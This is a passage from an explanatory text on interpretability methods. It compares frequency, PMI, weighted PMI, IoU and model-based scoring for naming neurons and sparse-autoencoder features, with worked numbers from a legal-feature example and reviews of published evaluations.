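Here $y_t$ is the number of times a group uses the word $t$, and $n$ is the group's total number of words. The $\alpha$ terms are a Dirichlet prior, which acts like imaginary words added to each group before counting. There are $\alpha_0$ of these in total, of which $\alpha_t$ are the word $t$. The final score is $\delta_t$ divided by its standard error. The variance of $\delta_t$ is approximately the sum of the reciprocals of the four quantities in the fractions, so a word with few occurrences has a large standard error and a low score.

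Dividing by the standard error and adding a prior solve different problems. The division removed the obscure words, but "the", "of" and "not" still ranked too high. Monroe and colleagues then set the prior in proportion to each word's frequency in Senate speeches on all topics, with 500 imaginary words per party per day. "The", "you", "not", "of" and "be" dropped out of the Republican top twenty, and forms of "alive", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessary" replaced them. These lists look better, but Monroe and colleagues judged them by eye, using their knowledge of the debate.

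The legal feature behaves similarly. If the method counts snippets instead of words, with a prior worth 100 imaginary snippets in each group, "estoppel" still has the highest $\delta_t$ at 8.5, compared with 4.1 for "judge". Dividing $\delta_t$ by its standard error lowers the score for "estoppel" to 1.5, while "judge" and "court" tie at 17.6.

| Score | the | court | judge | estoppel | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
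| Frequency | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.03 | the |
| idf | 0.15 | 5.06 | 6.97 | 11.70 | estoppel |
| tf-idf | 0.14 | 3.04 | 2.79 | 0.35 | court |
| Class-based tf-idf | 28.9 | 147.4 | 148.5 | 20.9 | judge |
| PMI | 0.08 | 4.32 | 5.64 | 6.64 | estoppel |
| Mutual information | 0.0002 | 0.0217 | 0.0199 | 0.0020 | court |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.05 | judge |
| Chi-squared | 2.8 | 1,128 | 1,956 | 297 | judge |
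| Log-odds with prior, divided by error | 1.2 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 1.5 | tie |

"Estoppel" ranks first only under idf and PMI, the two scores that give no weight to how much of the unit a term covers. Some of the other specificity scores rank "court" first, and the rest rank "judge" first.

### One scale from frequency to specificity

The choice between "court" and "judge" becomes easier to see in a formula with a dial. Weighted PMI multiplies the penalty for a term's overall frequency by a factor λ:

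$$\mathrm{wPMI}_\lambda(t,u) = \log_2 p(t\mid u) - \lambda \log_2 p(t)$$

At λ = 0 the penalty disappears and the ranking is by frequency. At λ = 1 the score is ordinary PMI.

| λ | the | court | judge | estoppel | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.07 | −0.74 | −1.32 | −5.06 | the |
| 0.2 | −0.04 | 0.27 | 0.07 | −2.72 | court |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.79 | 2.16 | 0.79 | judge |
| 1 | 0.08 | 4.32 | 5.64 | 6.64 | estoppel |

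The winning word changes at about 0.14, 0.31 and 0.79. The four words win in the same order as they did when the stop list's cut-off became stricter, which makes sense because both procedures penalise words that are common in the collection.

A little algebra shows what the dial trades off. Recall is $p(t\mid u)$, and precision is $p(t\mid u)\,p(u)/p(t)$. Substituting these into the formula gives

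$$\mathrm{wPMI}_\lambda(t,u) = (1-\lambda)\log_2 \mathrm{recall} + \lambda \log_2 \mathrm{precision} - \lambda \log_2 p(u)$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so λ is the share of the weight that goes to precision. At λ = 0.5 the two quantities count equally. Frequency and specificity are therefore the two ends of one scale, and anyone who argues for using only one is arguing that the other should get no weight.

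Sievert and Shirley (2014), in *LDAvis*, give users this dial as a slider. LDAvis displays the output of topic models, which describe each topic as a list of word probabilities. Its "relevance" score for word $w$ in topic $k$ is

$$r(w,k\mid\lambda) = \lambda \log \phi_{kw} + (1-\lambda)\log\frac{\phi_{kw}}{p_w}$$

Here $\phi_{kw}$ is the word's probability in the topic and $p_w$ is its probability in the whole collection. The ratio of the two is the word's "lift", and the logarithm of lift is PMI. The formula simplifies to $\log\phi_{kw} - (1-\lambda)\log p_w$, which is weighted PMI with the scale reversed. In LDAvis, a setting of 1 ranks words purely by frequency, and 0 ranks them purely by specificity.

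One topic in the LDAvis paper came mainly from a newsgroup about motorcycles. Its five most frequent terms were "out", "up" and three placeholders for e-mail addresses and numbers. When terms were ranked with LDAvis's λ set to 1/3, which is equivalent to λ = 2/3 in weighted PMI, the top five were "oil", "plastic", "pipes", "fluid" and "lights".

### Rare words

The usual objection to specificity weighting is that it fills labels with rare words. Defenders reply that one can ignore words below a minimum count, smooth the counts, use a prior, or set λ below 1. The objection combines two complaints, and how good these replies are depends on which one applies. A rare word may score high by chance, or its score may be reliable but the word may describe only a small part of the unit.

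A minimum count is only a rough guard against words that rank high by luck. Monroe and colleagues cite a published list of the baby names that best signal highly educated parents, which included only names with at least 10 uses in the records. They suspect that its top names, such as Lucienne and Glynnis, each barely passed that threshold. In the legal example, a minimum of five snippets would remove "estoppel", but a word that occurs in exactly five snippets, all active, would then take first place with the same 6.64 bits.

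Smoothing, which adds imaginary occurrences to the real ones, is more gradual. Sievert and Shirley allow for it in their estimate of $p_w$. If a program adds five imaginary snippets to the total for each word in the example, the PMI of "estoppel" drops to 5.23 and "judge" ranks first with 5.56. The PMI of "judge" falls very little because the word already has 80 snippets. The number added is a choice, though, and with three imaginary snippets "estoppel" would still rank first.

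A prior proportional to the background frequencies pulls every word's share in the unit toward its background share, but it doesn't change the order of the words' PMI scores, so it doesn't lower the rank of rare words. Monroe and colleagues got rid of the obscure words by dividing by the standard error.

More data weakens these corrections, which is appropriate if the problem is chance. If the probing dataset were a hundred times larger and every count grew in proportion, "estoppel" would occur in 300 snippets, all of them active. It would pass any reasonable minimum count, and adding five imaginary snippets would leave its PMI at 6.62, again ahead of "judge". Chance would no longer be a plausible explanation for the association, but the word would still be missing from 97% of the snippets the feature responds to.

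Only the last reply addresses this second complaint. Weighted PMI depends only on shares, so its scores would be the same on the larger dataset, and "judge" would still win at λ = 0.5. Because the scores don't depend on how many snippets each share is based on, λ is also a poor protection against luck. A reliable program needs both a correction for small samples and a λ below 1.

### Choosing λ

Sievert and Shirley tested which setting helps people most. They fitted 50 topics to 13,695 newsgroup posts and recruited 29 colleagues at AT&T. For each topic, a participant saw five terms, ranked at a randomly chosen setting, and had to pick which of three newsgroups had contributed the most words to the topic. The other two options were the newsgroups that had contributed the second and third most.

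For topics of medium difficulty, participants were right about 70% of the time at the best LDAvis setting, roughly 0.6, compared with an estimated 63% for frequency alone and 53% for lift alone. Lift alone did worst even though the task was to tell related subjects apart, which should favor distinctive words. The setting had a statistically significant effect overall, but the percentages come from a curve fitted to 14 topics, so 0.6 is approximate.

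It corresponds to λ = 0.4 in weighted PMI, which would name the legal feature "judge". But the best name depends on its purpose, which can't be determined from the counts. "Court", which weighted PMI picks when λ is between 0.14 and 0.31, would be more useful to someone sorting features into law, medicine and sport. Someone comparing fifty legal features might want a λ of 0.7 or more. Researchers can tune λ against correct answers only where they have them, as in tests on neurons with known labels.

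The user also chooses the background collection, and this choice can matter more than λ. If 60% of the background texts contained "court", the word's PMI would be zero, and its score would not exceed zero for any λ up to 1.

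## The case for choosing the label that best predicts activity

Frequency weighting and specificity weighting both choose a label by counting words. A third approach treats a label as a hypothesis about when the unit is active. A researcher uses each candidate to predict the unit's activity on a set of inputs and keeps the one that predicts it best. Oikarinen and colleagues say a label should give people an understandable approximation of the function that turns an input into the unit's activation. Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a classifier, a rule for sorting texts by whether they activate a feature.

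Under this criterion, a word gets no credit for being common or rare unless that helps prediction, and the label doesn't have to occur in the text. Suppose a reader of the 10,000 snippets judges that the label "court proceedings" fits 90 of the 100 that activate the legal feature and 30 of the other 9,900. This label would predict the feature's activity far better than any of the four single words, but a program that counts words would never propose it if the phrase is missing from the snippets.

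### Misses and false alarms

Suppose someone predicts that the legal feature is active wherever a certain term occurs. Active snippets that lack the term are misses, which lower recall, and inactive snippets that contain it are false alarms, which lower precision.

Frequency ranks terms by recall, which ignores false alarms, so "the" comes first. PMI ranks them by precision, which ignores misses, so "estoppel" comes first even though it is absent from 97 of the 100 active snippets.

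Intersection over union (IoU) counts both kinds of error. It divides the number of correct hits by the number of snippets that are active, contain the term, or both:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{N_{11}}{N_{11}+N_{01}+N_{10}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{recall}} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{precision}} - 1$$

| Term | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
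| court | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| judge | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| estoppel | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

"Judge" scores highest, although it has neither the best recall nor the best precision. IoU can never exceed the lower of the two, so "the" and "estoppel" both score close to zero. The description "court proceedings" would score 0.69.

Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to pets. The labels "pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" all have perfect precision. Only "pet" has a perfect IoU, while "dog" scores 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

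IoU has no λ to set, but it involves a similar choice because it weights misses and false alarms equally. If each miss counted more than 3.6 times as much as a false alarm, "court" would beat "judge". Someone screening texts for a dangerous subject might weight misses that heavily, since a false alarm only requires a second look. Plain accuracy is a poor alternative for rare features. A label that applied to nothing would be correct on about 99% of the snippets, and "estoppel" would beat "judge" by 99.03% to 99.00%.

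### Language models as label writers

A program can calculate IoU for every word in a list, but a person or a model has to write descriptions like "court proceedings". In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write them. GPT-4 read text snippets in which a neuron was active, with the activation listed beside each token, and wrote a short description. To test the description, the researchers had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Later papers call this method simulation scoring.

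GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. According to OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, more than 1,000 labels (about one in 300) scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

Some of the high scores were also misleading. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a unit from this work that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covers every use of "stop" still gets a high score, because the score depends much more on recall than on precision. The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are sparser and more specific.

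The choice of test texts helps explain the bias. According to Paulo and colleagues, researchers usually test a label on a mix of the snippets with the highest activations and randomly drawn ones. Random text seldom contains "stop", so a label that is too broad produces few false positives in the test.

The labelling prompts have a similar gap. Paulo and colleagues show the labelling model only active snippets and ask for the text features that are "common in the examples", which is close to telling it to weight by frequency. The model may know that "the" is a poor name for anything, but the prompt gives it no evidence against "court", because it omits the snippets that contain "court" without activating the feature.

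OpenAI found it could raise scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise the label based on the neuron's responses to them. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) build a longer procedure on the same idea. They group a neuron's active snippets by meaning, draft a label for each group with recall in mind, then use the neuron's activations to revise it for precision. These labels predicted activations better than labels written in a single step.

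### Detection scoring

Paulo and colleagues replaced the prediction of exact activations with an easier task. In detection scoring, a language model reads a label and several texts and predicts which texts activate the feature, without having to identify the token responsible. They estimate that, with the same open model, detection scoring costs $588 per 100,000 features and the cheaper version of simulation scoring costs $3,600. Detection scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with people's ratings of 81 labels, about the same as simulation scores (0.60).

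In their main comparisons, they tested each label on 100 active and 100 inactive texts, with ten active texts from each tenth of the activation range. Testing only on the strongest examples would not have shown that labels written from those examples are too narrow.

Detection scoring can measure precision as well as recall because it includes inactive texts, but it measures precision badly if those texts are a random sample. In the legal example, only 40 of the 9,900 inactive snippets contain "judge". A random sample of 100 inactive snippets has about a two-thirds chance of including none of those 40. The word's precision would then appear to be 100% when it is 50%.

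Using equal numbers of active and inactive texts also changes the ranking. If the scoring model applies each term literally, the expected accuracy on the 200 texts is 79% for "court" and only 70% for "judge", so "court" ranks higher despite its lower IoU. The false alarms that count against "court" come from snippets where the feature is inactive, which make up 99% of all snippets but only half of this test.

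EleutherAI, Paulo's research group, made the same criticism of its own method in a 2024 blog post, calling random counterexamples a weak signal for precision. The group also had a language model write ten texts from each label and checked whether they activated the feature. For a significant fraction of labels, they did not. The labels may have left out necessary context, but the group notes that the writing model may also have caused the failures.

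Other tests of precision found similar problems. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked whether GPT-2's neurons are active on all the texts that fit GPT-4's labels and on no others. Even for the neurons that GPT-4 rated as best explained, precision was only 0.64. A high score for a whole dictionary is also weak evidence, since random baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries.

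### Showing what does not activate the unit

A labelling prompt can also include inactive texts, but their usefulness depends on which ones are chosen. Jiang and colleagues choose their ten active and ten inactive phrases at random. For the legal feature, about nine of the ten inactive snippets would contain "the", which is enough to rule it out as a label. But there is only a 22% chance that at least one contains "court", and a 4% chance for "judge". In most prompts, then, "court" would look perfectly distinctive, and it would also be more frequent than "judge" in the active snippets. Much like a stop list, the ten-and-ten prompt removes the most common words but does little to separate the rest.

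Counterexamples test a label more strictly when they closely resemble the feature's active examples. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for similar sentences that do not activate the feature and use them to reject labels that are too broad. They report that the method exposes biases in existing labelling techniques. They also break each label into components and refine it step by step, so we cannot credit the counterexamples alone for better labels from the full system.

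Suppose the test for the legal feature draws its 100 inactive snippets from those that contain "court" or "judge". If no inactive snippet contains both words, there are 280 to draw from, and 240 of them contain "court". The next table compares the expected results, assuming "the" is as common in these snippets as in the other inactive ones.

| Measure | the | court | judge | estoppel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
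| IoU on all 10,000 snippets | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Share correct, random inactive snippets | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Share correct, similar inactive snippets | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

With similar snippets, "judge" moves ahead of "court", as it does on the full data. But "court" now scores below "the" and below chance, which is too low given that a snippet containing "court" is 20 times as likely as a random one to activate the feature. Close counterexamples are useful for finding false alarms but not for estimating how common they are. To measure a label's precision in ordinary text, a researcher has to weight the sampled texts by how often texts of that kind occur.

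*SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a labelling model directly on feedback about how strongly features respond. In one of its two published examples, the feature's label on Neuronpedia, a public website for feature labels, was instructions for web development. Texts written from that label did not activate the feature. The trained model's label named the Dart programming language and specific terms in its code, and texts written from it produced high activations. In the other example, Neuronpedia's label was third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

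Both corrections made the label narrower, as one would expect, because checking whether texts written from a label activate the feature measures precision. This check can't detect what the label leaves out. A label that mentioned only one of several film titles might produce equally high activations. We also can't tell from two selected cases how often the training helps.

### Labels from output tokens and weights

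Predicting when a feature is active may be the wrong test if the feature is easier to understand by its effect. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature in Pythia, a small language model, that is active on assorted function words and punctuation. The labelling model found no pattern in these, but it did find one in the tokens that the feature makes more likely, which included "her", "she" and "herself". Detection scoring can't easily test the label "promotes gendered pronouns", because the scoring model would have to predict from a text whether Pythia was about to write such a pronoun.

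Across many features, giving the labelling model extra information of this kind did not significantly improve the scores and sometimes led to vaguer labels. But the scores measured how well labels predict activity, so they could have missed an improvement in describing effects. Paulo and colleagues tested effects separately. They changed a feature's activation while the model wrote and measured how much the resulting text helped in guessing the label. Features that scored low on a test of activity tended to score slightly higher on this one.

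Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare a feature with the model's vocabulary without running any text through the model. They multiply the weights that detect the feature by the model's token embeddings to find the input tokens likely to activate it, and they use the feature's direction and the unembedding matrix to find the output tokens it promotes. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Because the ranking is not based on word counts, common words have no automatic advantage and the program needs no stop list.

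Most features do not produce such tidy lists. Liu and Deng count a feature as having a clear token meaning if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. On the output side, an average of 24% of features meet these criteria in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the output-side share rises from almost zero in the first layers to more than 50% in the last, while the input side shows the reverse pattern.

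These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs. Liu and Deng set each one at the median for a single layer, so at most half of that layer's features could pass. The spelling requirement also makes it harder for features that cover a subject to pass. A feature that promoted "court", "judge" and "estoppel" might well fail because the words are spelled so differently. The labels that do pass seem to describe real effects. The researchers switched off features with these labels and compared them with matched features that had no clear token meaning. In 88% to 100% of pairs, the score of the top token changed more for the feature with the clear meaning.

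In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn a feature's direction directly into words. They add the direction to the model's internal state and train the model's later layers to write a label. They trained the largest version on 48,000 features with Neuronpedia labels. Another model had filtered these for a coherent pattern, specific wording and consistent support from the examples.

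The trained model's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3% of unseen features in an ordinary sample and 56.1% in a sample with stricter filtering. Agreement reached 80.5% on strictly filtered features from the start of the dictionary. The same model without training agreed on at most 2.5% of features.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a label can agree with Neuronpedia's and still be inaccurate, because Neuronpedia's labels also come from top-activating examples. A model trained on those labels may inherit their errors and any tendency to be too broad or too narrow. In some cases, which Meng and colleagues selected as illustrations, the trained model's label looks better than Neuronpedia's. For a feature whose strongest token is always "forever", Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the trained model's is "forever".

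### When many features share a label

A label can predict a feature's activity without distinguishing that feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured how often this happens among 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand for an earlier paper, *Sparse Feature Circuits*. There are only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features share a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", belongs to 101 features.

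McCann expresses the loss in bits. If $N$ features have labels and $n_a$ of them have the label $a$, the information that a label gives about which feature it names is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

If every feature had its own label, the sum would be zero, and a label would supply all 9.50 bits needed to pick one feature out of 722. The real labels supply about 6.65 bits. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely features after reading the label. The label "plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93 of the missing bits.

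McCann's paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its counts do not quite add up. McCann reports 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, or 747 in total, and mentions one duplicate, which leaves 24 features unexplained. The gap is too small to affect the main finding, but it should make readers cautious about the decimals.

How the experts chose the features matters more. Of the 15 most common labels, 13 concern grammatical number, such as "plural subjects" and "promotes singular verbs", and these cover 307 features, or 43% of the set. This suggests that many of the features came from subject-verb agreement tasks. McCann says the Gemma features share labels more often largely because more of them come from the same conceptual region. A random sample of features from a dictionary would cover more topics, and its features would probably share labels less often.

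Grammatical number does not explain all of the shared labels. Without the features that have those 13 labels, 415 remain, and 286 of them (69%) still share a label. Some of the less common labels may also concern number, so the percentage for subjects unrelated to number could be lower.

Sharing a label between layers is often harmless, because each feature is also identified by its model, layer and number. If a model represents the same concept in several layers, giving those features the same name is informative, and McCann lists this as a limitation. But features in the same layer and component also share labels. The 101 "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 combinations of layer and component, an average of between five and six in each. For the 15 most common labels together, the average is about three. All ten features labelled "she" are in the same layer and component, so the label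 doesn't help someone who wants to switch off one of them.

The experts often knew more about the features than they put in the labels, which average just under three words. Their notes on the "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific writing and use in several languages. Some of these details would have made the names more distinctive but longer.

McCann expects machine-written labels to collide even more often but did not measure them. They might well collide less under the same count, because they are usually longer and long descriptions seldom match word for word, but that would not make them more distinctive. Meng and colleagues' labels include "recent events" and "recent events and time" for two features whose directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.178, where 1 would mean the same direction. An exact count treats these labels as different, just as it separates "promotes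 plural verbs" from "promotes plural verb forms" in the human set.

### Comparing a feature with its neighbours

Detection scoring can miss that two features share a label because it tests one feature at a time. Suppose one feature is active on 100 snippets about bail and another on 100 different snippets about sentencing. Both are labeled "criminal courts", which fits those 200 snippets and no others. For each feature, the label has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. But in a balanced test with 100 active snippets and 100 random inactive ones, only about one of the inactive snippets will activate the other feature, so the label should be right on 99.5% of the test.

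McCann proves that two features with the same label and exactly the same active texts must get the same detection score. This isn't much of a fault, because no description of the inputs could tell such features apart. The case of bail and sentencing is more troubling, because better labels exist and the test gives almost no reason to look for them. IoU on all the snippets would be 0.5, which would reveal the problem.

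McCann proposes discrimination scoring to detect it directly. For each target feature, a program finds several similar features, called neighbours. For each neighbour, it draws pairs of texts in which one text activates only the target and the other activates only the neighbour. A scoring model reads the target's label and estimates how likely each text is to activate the target. The discrimination score is the share of pairs in which the target's text gets the higher estimate. The label "criminal courts" would score about 0.5 against the sentencing feature, no better than chance, while "bail hearings" should score close to 1. McCann estimates that using eight neighbours with four pairs each takes roughly 32 times as much computation as a detection score.

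In effect, this is specificity weighting with a much narrower background collection. The label has to separate the feature from its closest neighbours, whereas PMI usually separates it from text in general. Another proposal, which needs less computation, divides the detection score by the number of features with the same label. That would reduce a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to 0.009, but a labelling model could avoid the penalty by adding a meaningless word to the label.

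McCann has not tried either score on machine-written labels, and the results of discrimination scoring will depend on how the program picks neighbours. McCann's version picks the features that are most often active on the same texts. The bail and sentencing features are never active on the same snippet, so they have no similarity by this measure and the program might never compare them. EleutherAI earlier tried a similar test with neighbours whose directions are close. That method would miss pairs like the two "recent events" features, whose directions are far apart. Choosing neighbours by the similarity of their labels would find both pairs.

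## Which weighting finds the right label when the answer is known

For most units nobody knows the right label, so researchers cannot check which weighting finds it. The output layer of an image classifier is an exception. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 1,000 output neurons, one for each class, and the right label for the neuron that detects sea lions is "sea lion". Researchers can also ask people to describe what a unit responds to, or to summarise an ordinary text, and treat their words as the answer. They can then run several weightings on the same material and see which comes closest to the answer.

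### Human descriptions of neurons

The program MILAN writes a short description of each neuron in an image network. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) tested it against human descriptions. For each of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, they took the 15 images that activated the neuron most, marked the regions where it was strongly active, and paid three people to describe what the regions had in common.

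They then trained two models on the answers. A captioning model estimates how likely a person is to write a given description after seeing a neuron's regions. A language model estimates how likely a person is to write that description regardless of the neuron. The description's PMI is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second.

Ranking descriptions by PMI alone tended to produce broken phrases, because PMI penalizes common function words such as "the". Suppose that leaving out "the" makes a phrase eight times less likely under both the captioning model and the language model. Each log-probability falls by 3 bits, the two falls cancel, and the ungrammatical phrase scores as well as the grammatical one. Hernandez and colleagues therefore used weighted PMI with λ = 0.2, which counts only a fifth of the language model's fall, so leaving out "the" lowers the score by 2.4 bits.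 As a further safeguard, MILAN ranks only 50 candidates, found by searching for phrases with high probability under the captioning model.

The program was trained on all the annotated networks except one, then tested by having it describe the neurons of the network left out. The scores below are BERTScores, which measure how closely two texts agree in meaning even if they use different words. Network Dissection, an older method, picks the concept with the highest IoU from a fixed list.

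| Network and its training images | Network Dissection | Captioning probability alone (λ = 0) | Weighted PMI (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet, Places | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The captioning probability serves as the frequency measure here, and adding a mild penalty for generic descriptions raised the score by 0.01 to 0.08 for all four networks. Hernandez and colleagues did not report scores for other values of λ, so the experiment supports a little specificity over none but does not show how much is best. It is also a poor test of IoU, because Network Dissection can name only concepts on its list, which has no clear equivalent for "splashes of water", and its one-word labels are at a disadvantage when compared with people's phrases.

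The human descriptions are an imperfect reference. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) point out in *CoSy* that people who see only the images that activate a neuron most strongly can describe those images well and still be wrong about the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues add that many neurons have no single correct description, because they respond to several unrelated things or to patterns that have no name. Annotators who see no inactive images also cannot tell whether a common property is distinctive. Such a reference might favour frequency, which makes the gain from the penalty somewhat more persuasive. Hernandez and colleagues present the comparison mainly as a sanity check on their trained models.

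### Class names as the answer

With output neurons, nobody has to guess what the unit does. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used them to compare four ways of matching words to neurons. Their program relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that convert images and texts into lists of numbers. CLIP's training makes the list for an image similar to the list for its caption. The program works in three steps:

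1. CLIP scores every candidate word against every image in the probing dataset. The result is a table with a row for each image and a column for each word.
2. The program runs the same images through the network and records the neuron's average activation on each one.
3. It compares the neuron's record with each word's column and chooses the word whose column is most similar.

The result depends on how the last step measures similarity. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. Rank reorder rearranges the neuron's activations to match the order of the word's scores and measures how much this changes the list.

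Weighted PMI uses only the 28 images that activate the neuron most. The program converts CLIP's scores into probabilities and multiplies the probabilities that the word describes each of these images. It then takes the logarithm and subtracts a penalty, weighted by λ = 0.6, for words that also fit the background collection, which consists of the top images of neurons throughout the layer.

A word that fits 27 of the images perfectly can still lose to another word if CLIP assigns it a probability near zero on the other one. Soft weighted PMI limits this effect. It uses 100 images and assigns each a probability of belonging to the neuron's examples, from 0.998 for the strongest down to 0.97. If $m$ is this probability and $p$ is the word's probability on the image, the image contributes a factor of $1 + m(p-1)$. When $p$ is zero, the factor is 0.002 for the strongest image and 0.03 for the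 weakest, so one misfit lowers the word's score by at most about 9 bits on the strongest image and 5 bits on the weakest.

Oikarinen and Weng tried the four measures on the output layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes from the ImageNet collection. To measure accuracy, they used the 1,000 class names as candidates and counted only exact matches. To measure sentence similarity, they used 20,000 common English words as candidates and compared the chosen word with the class name using a language model. The averages cover four probing datasets, including one that combines ImageNet with Broden, a collection of annotated images.

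| Measure | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 images | Accuracy, Broden images | Accuracy, ImageNet images | Average accuracy | Average sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 8.5% | 5.7% | 15.9% | 10.4% | 0.258 |
| Rank reorder | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% | 68.4% | 0.426 |
| Weighted PMI | 23.8% | 47.1% | 87.0% | 61.2% | 0.448 |
| Soft weighted PMI | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 76.8% | 0.453 |

Soft weighted PMI has the best averages, but the table can't show whether full specificity (λ = 1) is the reason, because the method also differs from ordinary weighted PMI in other ways, including the number of images and the treatment of misfits. With 20,000 words to choose from, its lead over ordinary weighted PMI almost disappears. Oikarinen and Weng also chose the settings for ordinary weighted PMI that gave the best results on the output neurons of this same network.

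The formula suggests another reason why λ = 1 works here. If $B_k$ is the set of top images for neuron $k$ and $C$ is the set of neurons in the layer, the score at λ = 1 is

$$\log|C| + \log\frac{p(t\mid B_k)}{\sum_{j\in C} p(t\mid B_j)}$$

The fraction is neuron $k$'s share of the word's total fit across the layer. In an output layer, "sea lion" fits one neuron far better than any other, so that neuron's share is close to 1. In a hidden layer, ten neurons might respond to dogs equally well. Each would have a tenth of the total for "dog", and the word would score 3.3 bits lower than if it fitted only one neuron. An accurate word that fits several neurons could therefore score lower than an odder one, and tests on output neurons would not reveal this problem.

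Oikarinen and Weng also compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection on a classifier of places, using the same images and list of concepts. Of the 267 output neurons whose correct name was on the list, CLIP-Dissect labelled 58.1% correctly and Network Dissection 43.8%. Network Dissection did worse even though it used human annotations showing where each concept appeared, while CLIP-Dissect used only CLIP's estimates. This favours the PMI score over IoU, but Network Dissection calculates IoU pixel by pixel, which may suit output neurons badly because they respond to a whole scene.

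Oikarinen and Weng judged that MILAN's labels for hidden neurons were often too generic. One version of MILAN labeled a neuron "vehicles" when it responded to buses. We would expect a λ as low as 0.2 to produce broad labels, but this is weak evidence. They were judging a rival method by eye, and they had trained the version in the bus example on neurons from a different image collection.

### Labels that are slightly wrong

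A labelling program more often has to choose between labels that both fit, such as "sea lion" and "animal", than between labels that are easy to tell apart, such as "sea lion" and "teapot". To test scores on these harder choices, Oikarinen and colleagues start from a correct label and make it slightly worse. They had already shown with their pets neuron that recall cannot separate "pet" from "animal" and precision cannot separate "pet" from "dog". Two tests extend that example to real units.

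The missing-labels test removes each input from the set the correct label applies to with a probability of one half, so the label behaves like one that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the label applies to twice as many as before, so it behaves like one that is too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. A score passes a test if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units.

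The tests used eight sets of units from image classifiers and two sizes of GPT-2, including output neurons, hidden neurons and directions trained to detect a known property. They also used simulated units that match their labels perfectly. The percentages below are averages for the real units.

| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when there are extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
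| Recall | 98.66% | 0.00% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.73% | 99.81% | Fails |
| IoU | 93.62% | 99.81% | Passes |
| Correlation | 99.41% | 99.92% | Passes |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.65% | 53.67% | Fails |
| Weighted PMI | 95.89% | 58.84% | Borderline |

Recall never falls when the label gets broader, because a broader label still covers every active input that the original covered. Narrowing the label by removing inputs at random leaves precision unchanged on average, so on real units precision rises about as often as it falls. On the simulated units it stays at exactly 1.

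The test favored IoU for hidden neurons, because nobody knew their correct labels and Oikarinen and colleagues used the label with the highest IoU instead. IoU also passed only on average. For the output neurons of one place classifier, it fell in just 57% of cases when labels were missing.

Weighted PMI gives recall a weight of 1 − λ and precision a weight of λ. For a unit that matches its label perfectly, the missing-labels test halves recall, which lowers the score by 1 − λ bits, and the extra-labels test halves precision, which lowers it by λ bits. The score therefore falls in both tests for any λ strictly between 0 and 1, whereas pure frequency (λ = 0) and full PMI (λ = 1) each fall in only one. At MILAN's setting of λ = 0.2, a label loses 0.8 bits if it covers half of what it should, but only 0.2 bits if it covers twice as much as it should.

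The average of 58.84% for extra labels combines very different results across the eight sets. Weighted PMI fell for 79% to 100% of units in five sets and for none in the other three, the output neurons of a place classifier and of both GPT-2 models. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute its failures to poor settings, especially a small λ.

λ is probably small for those three sets because their lists of labels contain no broader alternatives. If every candidate is a single place or token, a researcher who tunes λ for accuracy has little reason to penalise breadth. Two results on an ImageNet classifier fit this explanation. In the extra-labels test, weighted PMI fell for 99.7% of the units when they included broader categories, but for none when they were single classes only.

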